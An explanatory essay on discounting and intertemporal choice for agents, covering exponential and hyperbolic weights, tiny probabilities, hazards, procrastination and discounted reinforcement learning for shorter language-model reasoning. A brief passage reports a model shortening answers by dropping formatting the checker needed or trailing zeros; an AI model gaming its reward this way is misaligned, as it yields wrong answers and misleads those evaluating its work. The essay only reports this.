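An option may also improve after the agent has given up on it. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example in which a safe action always pays 1/2. A second action pays nothing until some unknown date and 1 in every period after that, but there is a 50% chance that the date never comes. The agent has a discount factor of 0.9. In period 0, there is a 25% chance that the second action already pays, and a single test raises the agent's expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.5875 per period (as a discounted average). But if a test in period 100 fails, the chance that the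 action will ever pay is only 1 in 103. Another test, however late, would then lower the average from that period on to at most 0.455. The agent therefore never tests the action again, and doesn't find out if it starts paying in period 150.

The same calculation works for other discount factors. A failed test rules out all later ones if it comes after period (2γ − 1)/(1 − γ). This cutoff is period 8 for γ = 0.9, 98 for γ = 0.99 and 998 for γ = 0.999. A more patient agent may therefore find further tests worthwhile for longer, but not indefinitely.

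Cohen and colleagues don't think an agent should keep testing forever, though. They prove that an agent that explores enough to guarantee it eventually acts optimally in any computable environment will almost certainly end up either destroyed or unable to reach anything that could destroy it. The proof assumes that no course of action gives the agent near-maximum reward forever. As a child, one of the researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, although it bothered him that he might be missing out on a great deal.

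## How does a small chance of a very late event enter the calculation?

If building the stock succeeds with probability p and otherwise yields nothing, the stock's expected value in period 0 is

pγ^D·S/(1 − γ).

Probability and delay each multiply the stock's value by a factor below 1, so we can convert one into the other. With γ = 0.95, halving the probability reduces the value as much as 13.5 more periods of delay would, and dividing the probability by ten reduces it as much as 45 more would. A one-in-a-million chance of a stock in period 50 is worth the same as a certain stock in about period 319.

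In the running example, lowering the chance of success to 1% reduces the stock's value from 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ of a unit to 1.1 × 10⁻²¹. The agent takes the single unit either way.

### Improbable prizes with and without a cap

If a single period can be worth at most M, an improbable prize that starts at date T is worth at most pMγ^T/(1 − γ). K one-off units now are worth more than any such prize if

T > ln(pM/(K(1 − γ))) / ln(1/γ).

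For K = 1 and M = 100, the agent can prefer a guaranteed stock to the single unit if the stock starts by period 148, but a stock with a 1% chance of arriving would have to start by period 58. If the chance is below 1 in 2,000, the agent prefers the single unit even if the stock would start immediately.

Without a cap, discounting doesn't stop the agent from choosing a very unlikely, very late stock over K units now. For any delay and any probability above zero, some finite stock is large enough to outweigh K. With a one-in-a-billion chance of success in period 1,000, the stock would need about 10³⁰ units per period to outweigh one unit now.

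If an agent doesn't discount, a cap on the value of each period doesn't limit the total. A stock of 100 units that lasts for 10¹⁵ periods is worth 10¹⁷ units to the agent. A one-in-a-billion chance of that stock is worth 100 million units, so the agent would give up 99 million units now and almost certainly get nothing. If the stock lasts forever, its undiscounted value is infinite, and any nonzero chance of it is worth more than any finite K.

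Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working.

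An agent that counts every year equally makes all of these trades. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory *reckless* if it recommends giving up any sure gain, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. They call it *timid* if it sometimes recommends turning down an arbitrarily large increase in a prize to avoid a tiny drop in its probability. They prove that every theory is reckless, timid or non-transitive. A non-transitive theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C. An agent that maximises expected value is reckless if it puts no upper limit on value and timid if it does.

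With a discount factor of 0.95 per year and equally good years, the devil's first five tickets are worth:

| Years of life | Probability | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 8.02 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 19.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 19.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.996 | 19.92 |

The discounter stops after three trades. It is timid in that it would not accept another 0.1% of risk for any number of extra years, because all the years after year 1,000 together are worth about 10⁻²¹ of a year to it.

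Beckstead and Thomas find both timidity and recklessness implausible for many kinds of goods. One of their objections to timid theories is that the best action may depend on events in remote regions of space and time that the agent can't influence. A discounted sum mostly avoids this objection because it values each period separately, so good fortune in one period doesn't make units in another worth less.

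The undiscounted version of the problem comes up in debates about longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions may affect the far future. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* tests this view without any time preference. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, he compares two ways to spend $1 million. Health programmes in the developing world would add 10,000 years of healthy life in expectation, while research on preventing pandemics might avert a catastrophe that would affect all later generations. Tarsney finds a robust case for the long-term option if we maximise expected value, but on some plausible assumptions that case depends heavily on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

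### An event that could come in any period

The stock might also appear at an unknown date. For example, the agent may be waiting for someone else's discovery, which has the same chance q of happening in every period, starting with period 1, until it happens. The chance that it comes in period t is q(1 − q)^(t−1), so the expected discount on the stock is

qγ + q(1 − q)γ² + q(1 − q)²γ³ + … = qγ/(1 − γ(1 − q)).

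If q = 0.001, the average wait is 1,000 periods, the same as the building time in the running example. With γ = 0.95, the expected discount is 0.00095/0.05095, or about 0.019, whereas the weight on a fixed delay of 1,000 periods is 5.3 × 10⁻²³. A stock of 100 units that arrives at random is therefore worth 37 one-off units to the agent, while one that arrives for certain in period 1,000 is worth almost nothing.

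Nearly all of this value comes from the chance that the event happens early. The share that comes from arrivals within the first n periods is 1 − (γ(1 − q))ⁿ:

| Periods | Chance that the event has happened | Share of the value |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.3% | 49% |
| 44 | 4.3% | 90% |
| 90 | 8.6% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.99% |

The agent is in effect betting on the 8.6% chance that the event happens within 90 periods.

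The agent will also give up a lot for this bet. Suppose it can wait for the event only by turning down one unit every period. The stream of single units is worth 20 and waiting is worth 37, so the agent waits. If nothing has happened after 90 periods, the chance of the event in each later period is still 0.1%, so waiting is still worth 37 and the agent continues. There is a 37% chance that it waits for 1,000 periods and gets nothing. Yet the same agent refuses to spend 1,000 periods building a stock that is certain to arrive.

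In general, the agent prefers waiting to the single units if

q > K(1 − γ)/(γ(S − K)).

For K = 1, S = 100 and γ = 0.95, it accepts an average wait of up to about 1,880 periods, but a fixed delay of at most 89 periods.

If m is the average wait, 1/q, the expected discount is 1/(1 + m(1 − γ)/γ). This is a hyperbolic function of m, with κ = (1 − γ)/γ = 0.053. Doubling the average wait from 1,000 to 2,000 periods therefore only about halves the value of the stock. But the agent still discounts each date exponentially, so its plans stay time-consistent.

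An agent with exponential discounting prefers a random date to a fixed date equal to its average. Exponential weights fall most steeply at the start, so the gain from an earlier arrival is larger than the loss from an equally later one. If a coin toss decides whether the stock comes now or in period 2,000, the average delay is 1,000 periods, but the expected weight is slightly more than one half. *An anticipated surprise-hazard framework for risky intertemporal choices* (2025) proves this preference for the case where the reward may come one period before or one period after some date, whatever the chances of each.

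Most people don't seem to maximise expected discounted utility. In *Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience*, DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2020) offered people real choices in which the prize was fixed but the date was random. Someone who maximised expected discounted utility would always prefer the random date to a fixed one with the same average, but almost all of the subjects chose the fixed date at least once.

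*Monotone Additive Statistics* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) shows that an agent can discount known dates exponentially and still handle random dates in many different ways, so exponential discounting of known dates doesn't by itself imply a preference for random dates. Under all of these rules, adding the same independent delay to two random dates doesn't change which one the agent chooses.

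One rule replaces a random date with its average and then discounts as usual. An agent that follows it treats a random arrival with an average date of 1,000 periods as a fixed delay of 1,000 periods, and puts almost no value on it. An expected-utility maximiser can't use this rule because it has to average the discounted values rather than the dates. With γ = 0.95, it treats the same arrival as a fixed delay of about 78 periods.

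This also matters when the agent builds the stock itself but doesn't know how long the work will take. Suppose there is a small chance that the stock in the running example will be ready after 10 periods instead of 1,000. The agent can work for 10 periods and go back to taking units if the stock isn't ready. Those 10 periods of work are worthwhile if the chance of early completion is at least about 0.7%, even though the agent would never do the full 1,000 periods.

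### A stock that can be lost

So far the stock has lasted forever once the agent had it. Now suppose that in every period there is a chance h, the hazard rate, of a disaster that destroys the stock, or the unfinished work, and makes rebuilding impossible. The stock is still there in period t with probability (1 − h)^t, since it has to survive every period up to then. Its value in period 0 is therefore

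S·(γ(1 − h))^D / (1 − γ(1 − h)).

This is the earlier formula for a permanent stock, with γ(1 − h) in place of γ. A hazard to the stock therefore acts like extra discounting, just as a risk to the agent's own life does. In the running example, an agent with no time preference and a hazard rate of 1% values the stock at 0.43 of a unit, so it takes the single unit instead. (If the agent doesn't know the hazard rate, its weights no longer fall exponentially.)

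Despite this equivalence, a hazard differs from pure time preference because the agent may be able to reduce it. For a stock of 100 units with a delay of 50 periods, halving the hazard rate changes the value as follows:

| | Value at h = 1% | Value at h = 0.5% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 6,050 | 15,566 | 2.6 times |
| γ = 0.95 | 78 | 109 | 1.4 times |

If the hazard is a flood, the agent might first build a wall that halves the risk. Building the wall delays the stock, and the hazard rate stays at 1% until the wall is finished. An agent with no time preference would work on the wall for up to 94 periods. An agent with γ = 0.95 would work on it for at most 5, because most of the floods the wall prevents come too late to matter to that agent.

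Protection matters even more if the stock takes longer to build. With a delay of 1,000 periods, halving the hazard multiplies the stock's value to the patient agent by about 300, from 0.43 of a unit to 133 units. The agent then turns down the single unit and builds the stock.

Hazards can also end on their own. If the danger of floods passes in period 1,000, a stock that faces a 1% hazard each period until then has a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting forever. That small chance makes the undiscounted value infinite again for the patient agent. Pure time preference continues after the danger ends, so a stock that starts in period 1,000 is still almost worthless to an agent with γ = 0.95.

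Tarsney includes a similar hazard in his comparison. He considers efforts to put the world into a better state that persists because the chance of leaving it in any period is low. Later events with other causes can cancel the difference these efforts make, so his models multiply the value at each date by the chance that no such event has happened yet. He also models a civilisation that settles other stars and whose value eventually grows as the cube of time. If growth is cubic from the start, halving a constant hazard makes the undiscounted total 16 times as large, because the late periods, when the civilisation is largest, get much more weight.

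### Probability as a ground for discounting

Some philosophers and economists reject pure time preference but still want to discount for risk. Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, asks when this is legitimate. He has in mind models for comparing climate policies, which leave out many things that could happen. He allows analysts to discount for an event on two conditions:

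- The event comes from outside the model, so its probability doesn't depend on the policy.
- Once it has happened, everything that follows is equally good or bad whichever policy was chosen.

Human extinction from a cause unrelated to the climate meets both conditions. It is equally likely under every climate policy, and once it happens, the choice of policy no longer matters. A plague that was equally likely under every policy would fail the second condition if the policy affected how many people were alive to be infected.

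These conditions rule out using a discount factor to account for the flood, because the wall changes the flood's probability. An agent that treated the 1% hazard as a fixed part of its discount factor would see no benefit in building a wall. Lattimore and Hutter mention an approach that avoids this mistake, in which the agent doesn't discount at all and represents every risk as part of its environment.

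The philosopher John Broome prefers a similar approach for policy, in which analysts list the possible scenarios, give each a probability and calculate the expected value openly. Mintz-Woo agrees that this would be ideal and would give the same answer as using a discount rate. But it would require analysts to put a value on outcomes such as human extinction, whereas a discount rate only requires them to know that the value is the same under every policy.

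Broome also objects that discounting makes judgements depend on when we make them. Someone living before Caesar's wars would have had to judge the world wars less bad than Caesar's, because they were further in the future. Mintz-Woo replies that such a person should have discounted the world wars only because they might never happen or might not be affected by anything done at the time. We know they happened, so we have no reason to discount them. Pure time preference can't explain the difference between the two judgements in this way, since it would apply even to an event that was certain.

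Mintz-Woo estimates the resulting rate from three ways in which climate policy could stop mattering:

| Event | Chance by 2100 | Discount rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from other causes | about 10% | 0.1% |
| Humans leave Earth | about 1% | 0.01% |
| Humans stay but no longer depend on the climate | about 1% | 0.01% |

The total is 0.12% a year. He takes the extinction rate from the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change, and the other two rates are his own tentative guesses.

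At this rate, the weight on a reward halves about every 580 years, compared with every 13.5 periods at γ = 0.95. If a period in the running example is a year, a reward delayed by 1,000 years has a weight of 0.30. The stock is then worth 30 times as much as the stream of single units, so the agent builds it. The risks that Mintz-Woo considers are therefore far too small to justify a discount factor of 0.95 per year.

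Mintz-Woo's estimate is much less secure over 1,000 years than over 80. He quotes the economist Partha Dasgupta's warning against building models as if we knew the risks 100 to 200 years ahead. Mintz-Woo tentatively suggests extending the same rate beyond that point, but admits he isn't certain this is justified.

### Trading success for speed

Delay and improbability reduce value in the same way, so a discounting agent may accept a lower chance of success in order to finish sooner. With γ = 0.95, it would prefer a 28% chance of completing the stock in 25 periods to the certainty of completing it in 50. An agent that cared only about success would choose the slower plan.

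The same trade-off arises in training language models to reason. These models write text in small pieces called tokens, and many write a long chain of reasoning before answering. In reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, a correct answer usually earns a reward of 1, however long the reasoning was. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) multiplies this reward by γ for every token of reasoning, so a correct answer earns more if it comes sooner.

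They show with a small example that this can go wrong. One policy always succeeds and is equally likely to take three or four steps. Another takes two steps but succeeds with probability 0.9. An agent prefers the faster policy if its discount factor is below about 0.93, and the reliable one if it is higher.

For discount factors close to 1, Ayoub and colleagues show that the value of a policy is approximately

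P·(1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)),

where P is its chance of success and L is the average length of its successful attempts. As γ approaches 1, the penalty for length shrinks towards zero, so even a small difference in P eventually outweighs it. Length then matters only between policies with the same chance of success. Any policy that remains best for all discount factors close enough to 1 therefore has the highest possible chance of success and, among the policies that achieve this, the shortest successful attempts.

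For any finite collection of problems, one discount factor is high enough for all of them. This is compatible with the earlier result that no discount factor is high enough for every permanent stock, because the delay there has no upper limit. But the factor may have to be very close to 1 when an answer takes hundreds of steps. Even at γ = 0.9999 per token, saving 100 tokens makes up for losing about 1% of the correct answers. At γ = 0.95, an answer that is certain to be correct but takes 200 tokens is worth only as much as a 1 in 28,500 chance of guessing right immediately.

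Ayoub and colleagues also derive a discount factor that is guaranteed to be high enough. It depends on the number of possible token sequences, which is so large for a language model that the guaranteed factor is far too close to 1 to be useful. In practice, they lower the factor as far as they can without reducing accuracy in training.

They trained four fairly small open models on mathematics problems, with and without discounting, and measured how often the first answer was correct:

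| Problems | Model | Accuracy without → with discounting | Average tokens without → with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.1% → 91.1% | 218 → 170 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 80.9% → 81.1% | 125 → 109 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5 7B | 64.8% → 64.6% | 491 → 385 |
| MATH | Llama 3 8B | 24.5% → 24.8% | 328 → 258 |
| AMC 2023 | Phi-4 | 51.0% → 61.0% | 1,134 → 716 |
| AMC 2023 | Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0% → 59.5% | 737 → 582 |
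| AIME 2025 | Phi-4 | 14.0% → 19.3% | 1,264 → 800 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen2.5 14B | 10.0% → 10.7% | 891 → 700 |
| Minerva | Phi-4 | 28.5% → 29.9% | 554 → 318 |
| Minerva | Qwen2.5 14B | 27.2% → 27.4% | 522 → 437 |
| Olympiad | Phi-4 | 36.9% → 35.7% | 1,060 → 708 |
| Olympiad | Qwen2.5 14B | 35.1% → 34.8% | 798 → 684 |

Answers became 13% to 43% shorter. Accuracy barely changed on the first two problem sets and fell by at most about one percentage point on any set. The large gains on AMC and AIME are weaker evidence that shorter reasoning is better, because these sets are small. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so Phi-4's improvement is fewer than two extra correct answers per run.

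The table also can't show how often discounting reduces accuracy, because Ayoub and colleagues considered only the discount factors at which training accuracy was at least as high as without discounting. For each model and training set, they reported the one of these that gave the shortest answers. They also let the discounted models make more attempts in training where needed, so that shorter answers wouldn't mean less training.

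The trade-off did appear in a separate experiment with a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, where lower discount factors reliably shortened answers to the GSM8K problems but could also make them less accurate. When Ayoub and colleagues discounted the whole response instead of only the reasoning, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, because the model sometimes shortened its responses by leaving out formatting that the automatic checker needed or by dropping zeros from the end of long numbers.

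## Does hyperbolic discounting favour the permanent stock?

If the agent chooses only once and can't change its mind, hyperbolic weights favour the stock over K one-off units, however large K is and however long the delay. If the offer of K units returns every period, the same agent may plan to build the stock but never start.

### An infinite sum

For κ = 1, the hyperbolic weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The third and fourth add up to more than 1/2, as do the next four, and the next eight. We can form such groups forever, so the sum has no upper limit. A smaller κ makes every later weight larger, and a larger κ divides each weight by at most κ, so the sum is infinite for any κ.

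A delay removes only the first D weights. For κ = 1, the first 1,000 add up to about 7.5, so the rest still add up to infinity. The hyperbolic discounter therefore values the stock in the running example infinitely more than the single unit, whereas the exponential discounter with γ = 0.95 values it at 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ units.

But the stock's value builds up very slowly. Its running total passes 1 after the agent has had the stock for 11 periods. It passes 1,000 only after about 22 million periods, and 10,000 after about 10⁴⁶.

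Small changes to the assumptions make the value finite. With a hazard rate of 0.1% from period 0 on, the stock is worth about 22 units. Lattimore and Hutter suggest raising 1 + κt to a power slightly above 1, which gives similar weights with a finite sum. The stock is worth about 500 units if the power is 1.1, but only about 0.1 if it is 2. So an agent whose weights resemble a hyperbola may still prefer the single unit.

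### Comparing running totals

If the alternative is a lasting unit, or one unit every period, both streams have infinite value, so we need another rule to rank them. A natural rule is to add up each plan's discounted value up to each date and prefer the plan whose total stays higher from some date onwards.

Under this rule, building the stock at once is better than never building it. With κ = 1, the builder is about 7.5 behind when the stock is ready and catches up within 79 periods. Without discounting, the builder would catch up in 11 periods.

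Comparing running totals doesn't always produce a best plan. Suppose the agent can keep enlarging the stock before using it, and each extra period of work adds one unit per period forever. Working one more period then gives up a finite amount and gains an infinite one, so the agent always keeps working and never uses the stock. Lattimore and Hutter rule out such cases by assuming that expected rewards shrink over time if the weights have an infinite sum. A permanent stock breaks that assumption, so we have to check that a best plan exists. One does exist when the stock has a fixed size.

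### Always ten periods from starting

Now suppose the offer of K units returns every period. If the agent takes units for a while before the stock is ready, it should take them first, when they have the most weight. So it only has to choose n, the number of periods before it starts to work.

Moving the start from period n to period n + 1 gains K units in period n and loses the S units that the stock would have provided in period n + D. Nothing else changes. The postponement is worthwhile if

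K/(1 + κn) > S/(1 + κ(n + D)),

which we can rearrange as

n < KD/(S − K) − 1/κ.

In the running example with κ = 1, the right-hand side is 1,000/99 − 1, or about 9.1. Postponing is worthwhile for n = 0 to 9 but not for n = 10, so the best plan is to take ten more units and start in period 10. Compared with starting at once, this plan gains 2.93 from the ten units and loses 0.99 from the stock.

In period 10, the agent does the same calculation. A unit available immediately again has a weight of 1, the stock is still 1,000 periods away, and the best plan is to start in ten periods. The agent reaches the same conclusion in every period, so it never builds the stock.

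The agent starts at once only if postponing by a single period isn't worthwhile. Setting n = 0 gives

D < (S/K − 1)/κ,

or 99 periods for K = 1, S = 100 and κ = 1. (At exactly 99, starting now and starting next period are equally good.)

| Delay D | Best time to start, judged in any period | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | now | the agent builds |
| 100 | next period | it never builds |
| 500 | in 5 periods | it never builds |
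| 1,000 | in 10 periods | it never builds |
| 10,000 | in 101 periods | it never builds |

An exponential discounter with γ = 0.95 also never builds a stock that takes 1,000 periods to complete, but it never intends to. The hyperbolic agent considers building soon infinitely better than never building in every period.

The hyperbolic agent's limit of 99 periods is close to the exponential agent's limit of 89, but it grows almost in proportion to S/K, while the exponential limit grows with the logarithm of S/K. If the stock were 10,000 units, the hyperbolic limit would be 9,999 periods and the exponential limit 179. For the agent to start on 1,000 periods of work, the stock would have to exceed 1,001 units under hyperbolic discounting and 1.9 × 10²² units under exponential discounting.

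A less steep hyperbola removes the problem in the running example. With κ = 0.05, the agent discounts the next period about as much as the exponential agent does, yet it immediately starts building any stock that takes less than 1,980 periods to build and, like an exponential discounter, finishes it.

### Preference reversal

In period 0, the agent with κ = 1 intends to give up the unit in period 10 for the 100 units that the stock will then provide in period 1,010. In period 10, it refuses the same trade:

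| Judged in | Value of the unit in period 10 | Value of the 100 units in period 1,010 |
|---|---|---|
| Period 0 | 0.091 | 0.099 |
| Period 10 | 1 | 0.0999 |

This is a **preference reversal**. The agent prefers the larger, later reward while both are far off, then switches to the earlier one as it gets close. Between period 0 and period 10, the value of the unit rises elevenfold, while that of the later units rises by only 1%.

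The same thing can happen with two rewards a day apart. According to Lattimore and Hutter, many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. A hyperbolic discounter with κ = 0.2 per day makes the same choices. From 30 days away, the $100 is worth 100/7, or 14.3, and the $110 is worth 110/7.2, or 15.3. When the $100 is available immediately, it is worth 100 and the $110 is worth only 91.7. The preference switches when the $100 is five days away.

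An exponential discounter can't switch its preference between $100 and $110 a day later as the rewards get closer. When the $100 is d days away, the agent values the rewards at 100γ^d and 110γ^(d+1). The second value is always 1.1γ times the first, so the agent prefers the $110 at every distance if γ is above 0.909 and the $100 at every distance if γ is below 0.909.

Preference reversals also occur with unpleasant tasks. In *Doing It Now or Later*, the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin compare seven hours of tedious work on 1 April with eight hours on 15 April. They think that virtually everyone would choose the seven hours if asked in February, but that most would put the work off if asked on the morning of 1 April. They base this on intuition and don't report an experiment.

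Rasmusen (2008) points out in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting* that a reversal depends on whether the agent attaches its weights to delays or to dates. The shape of the discount function alone doesn't cause one. Suppose the agent gave period 10 a weight of 1/11 and period 1,010 a weight of 1/1,011, and kept those weights when period 10 arrived. The stock would still have the higher discounted value, 0.099 to 0.091, so the agent would start work as planned and have its stock in period 1,010. The hyperbolic agent instead measures delays from the current period, so its weights for those dates change as time passes.

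Rasmusen gives the example of planning for his eight-year-old daughter. He might discount her consumption at 10% a year until 2015 and at 5% after that, because he expects her to become more patient. His plan stays consistent because the change happens on a fixed date. If he always applied 10% to the next seven years and 5% to the years beyond, he would keep revising the plan.

### Which weights are time-consistent

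Lattimore and Hutter prove a general version of this point, in which the agent can use a different list of weights in each period. Its plans are time-consistent in every environment if and only if each later list is proportional to the original list over the remaining periods.

One half of the proof is easy. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of plans, so an agent whose weights change only in this way has no reason to revise its plan.

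For the other half, suppose an agent must choose between rewards at two different dates. We can size the rewards so that the agent is indifferent under its original weights. If the ratio of the two weights later changes, it will come to prefer one of the rewards. We can then make the other reward very slightly larger, so that the agent prefers it at first and switches later. A time-consistent agent must therefore keep the ratio between any two weights the same, so it can change its weights only by multiplying them all by the same number.

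Strotz showed in 1955 that if the weights depend only on the delay, they must be exponential for the agent to be consistent over time. Let w(t) be the weight at delay t. The ratio of the weight on period 11 to the weight on period 10 is w(11)/w(10) seen from period 0 and w(1)/w(0) seen from period 10. Consistency requires these ratios to be equal, and the same argument works for every other pair of neighbouring periods. The weights must therefore fall by the same proportion every period, which makes them exponential. For the hyperbolic agent with κ = 1, the two ratios are 11/12 and 1/2.

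Small departures from consistency do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter measure the distance between two lists of weights by adding up their differences over all remaining periods. They prove that an agent with rewards between 0 and 1 loses at most about the sum of these distances, as judged by its original weights. Rounding errors in exponential weights can therefore cause only a small loss. The hyperbolic agent has no such guarantee, because with κ = 1 its weights shift by a total of 1 from each period to the next.

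An agent that looks a fixed number of steps ahead can do much worse than one with rounding errors. If it considers only the current step and the next, it never collects any of Lattimore and Hutter's growing rewards of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Its weights change drastically as it moves. For example, it gives step 2 no weight at step 0 and full weight at step 1.

For an exponential discounter, collecting at step t is worth γ^t·(t + 1)/(t + 2) from the start. With γ = 0.95, this comes to:

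| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.800 | 0.833 |
| Value at step 0 | 0.500 | 0.633 | 0.677 | 0.686 | 0.679 |

The best step is step 3, and the agent still prefers it when it gets there, because 0.8 now is worth more than 0.95 × 0.833 ≈ 0.79 at the next step.

An inconsistent agent doesn't always postpone forever, though. In this example, a hyperbolic agent with κ = 0.05 also collects at step 3, and one with κ = 1 collects 1/2 immediately. Many game-playing programs search a fixed number of moves ahead, as the two-step agent does, but Lattimore and Hutter say these programs rarely seem to suffer from this inconsistency, presumably because few games keep offering a slightly larger reward for waiting.

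### Naive agents

The quasi-hyperbolic weights, 1 for the present and βδ^t for later periods, make procrastination easier to analyse because all the inconsistency comes from β. They also change the result for the permanent stock, because their tail is exponential and so has a finite sum.

If β = 0.5, δ = 0.99 and the offer of one unit returns every period, an agent that starts now instead of next period gives up one unit for 100 units in period D, which are worth 100βδ^D. The agent therefore starts at once if the delay is at most 389 periods. When it compares two later starting dates, β reduces both sides equally and drops out, so it approves of starting in the future for delays of up to 458 periods. For delays between 390 and 458 periods, it always plans to start next period and never does, and for longer delays it doesn't plan to start at all. The stock in the running example takes 1,000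 periods, so this agent turns it down, as an ordinary exponential discounter would.

Such an agent's behaviour also depends on whether it foresees its reversals. A **naive** agent believes its later selves will carry out the plan it now prefers, while a **sophisticated** agent correctly predicts what they will do.

O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, compare the two on a task with an immediate, one-off cost and a benefit in every period after that. This is a permanent stock that takes a single period to build. Suppose the cost is 10 and the benefit is 1 per period forever, with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.99 as before. From the next period on, the benefits are worth 0.99/0.01, or 99, before we apply β. Doing the task now is therefore worth

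−10 + 0.5 × 99 = 39.5,

and doing it in d periods is worth

0.5 × 0.99^d × (99 − 10) = 44.5 × 0.99^d.

Doing the task next period is worth 44.1, compared with 39.5 for doing it now, because waiting halves the weight on the cost and loses only one period's benefit. The naive agent waits, confident that it will act next period, and makes the same choice when next period comes. It never does the task, although in every period it values doing it immediately at 39.5, compared with 0 for never doing it.

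The duration of the benefit hardly matters to this decision. For these values of β and δ, the naive agent acts only if the cost is less than about 0.98 times the benefit *per period*, because it compares today's cost with the loss from waiting one period. So it might never pay 10 units for a stock that would repay the cost in ten periods and keep yielding benefits forever.

### Agents that foresee their reversals

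The sophisticated agent has the same preferences, but it correctly predicts how long it would wait. Since 44.5 × 0.99^d is larger than 39.5 only up to d = 11, it tolerates a delay of at most 11 periods. If waiting would mean a delay of 12, it acts immediately.

The agent's expectations about its later selves must be consistent. If it knows that it will act in period 11, it waits in periods 0 to 10. It acts in period 11 only if it expects that waiting would delay the task by 12 periods, to period 23. By the same reasoning, the first date could be any period from 0 to 11, so there are 12 possible outcomes, and O'Donoghue and Rabin's theory doesn't determine which one happens. In all of them, the agent does the task by period 11.

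If we leave out β, doing the task at once is worth 89. The sophisticated agent loses at most 9.3 of this by waiting, and the naive agent loses all of it.

Agents can also be *partially* naive: they expect to reverse their preferences but underestimate how strongly. Suppose an agent has β = 0.5 but thinks its later selves will have β = 0.52. It predicts that they will tolerate a delay of at most 10 periods, so it expects to act within 11 periods if it waits now. It finds that delay barely tolerable, so it waits. When the predicted date comes, it reasons the same way and waits again, so it never acts. In this example, an error of 0.02 is enough to cause endless delay, but an error of 0.01 would do no harm. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that for any error, however small, there is some task that the agent puts off forever.

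A better option can make a naive agent worse off. Suppose the agent could instead do a smaller task, in which it gives up 0.5 once and gains 0.6 per period forever. If this were the only task, the agent would do it at once. But if it can do only one of the two tasks, it prefers the large one because that is worth more. Each period it plans to do the large task in the next period, so it does neither. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's example, a person might join a retirement plan immediately if there were one way to invest, but put off joining indefinitely if she first had to find the best of several.

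Most long-run goals take more than one period of work. *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2002) studies projects with two stages, where the benefits begin only after the second. A naive agent may do the first stage and never the second. With β = 0.5, δ = 0.99 and a benefit of 1 per period, it puts 0.5 units of effort into an easy first stage because it expects to put 10 into the second stage next period. It never does, so the 0.5 is wasted. If the harder stage came first, the agent would never start and would waste no effort.

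For a fixed total effort, a naive agent is most likely to finish if both stages take the same effort, because it gets stuck on the harder stage. But if it can divide the work as it likes, it tends to leave as much as possible for later. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that this makes it more likely to start without finishing.

Foresight can also do harm. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin find that when the *reward* is immediate, sophisticated agents act too early. Suppose an agent with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 owns a tree that yields 4 units of timber if cut down in period 1, 7 in period 2, 12 in period 3 or 20 in period 4. In period 3, the agent would take the 12 units because the 20 are worth only 10 to it. A naive agent doesn't foresee this, so it waits in periods 1 and 2 for the 20 units and ends up with 12. A sophisticated agent knows that in period 2 it would take the 7 units, because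 waiting would bring only 12, worth 6 to it then. In period 1, those 7 units are worth 3.5 to it, so it cuts the tree down for 4.

### Later selves as opponents

Lattimore and Hutter describe the sophisticated agent's problem as a game with one player per period, each with its own weights. In one example, the first player can take 4 units at once, or take 1 unit and pass the decision on. The second player then chooses between 3 units immediately and 1 unit followed by 3. The first player gives the three periods weights of 2, 1 and 2, so taking the 4 units is worth 8 to it, while passing is worth 5 if the second player takes the immediate 3 units and 9 if it waits. The second player gives the remaining two periods weights of 3 and 1, so it prefers the immediate 3 units, by 9 to 6. The first player would therefore get only 5 by passing, so it should take the 4 units.

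Lattimore and Hutter prove that, under their assumption about shrinking rewards, such a game always has a solution in which no player gains by departing from it alone. There may be more than one solution, and there are two for the agent that looks two steps ahead and never collects a reward. In one, it would collect at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and in the other, at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on. It passes up a reward only if it knows that it will collect the next one. Since the first player can choose between the solutions, it does best to move on once and collect 2/3. This is less than the exponential discounter's 4/5, but much more than the zero it gets by never collecting.

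### Commitment

An agent that foresees its reversals may want to restrict its later choices. Rasmusen mentions people who join savings plans that penalise them if they stop saving, and O'Donoghue and Rabin mention alcohol clinics and Christmas clubs, in which members put money aside for the holidays. O'Donoghue and Rabin take such arrangements as evidence that people are at least partly sophisticated, since a naive person would see no need for them. But they note that people often fail to give up smoking while predicting they will have the willpower tomorrow, so they think most people are somewhere between naive and sophisticated.

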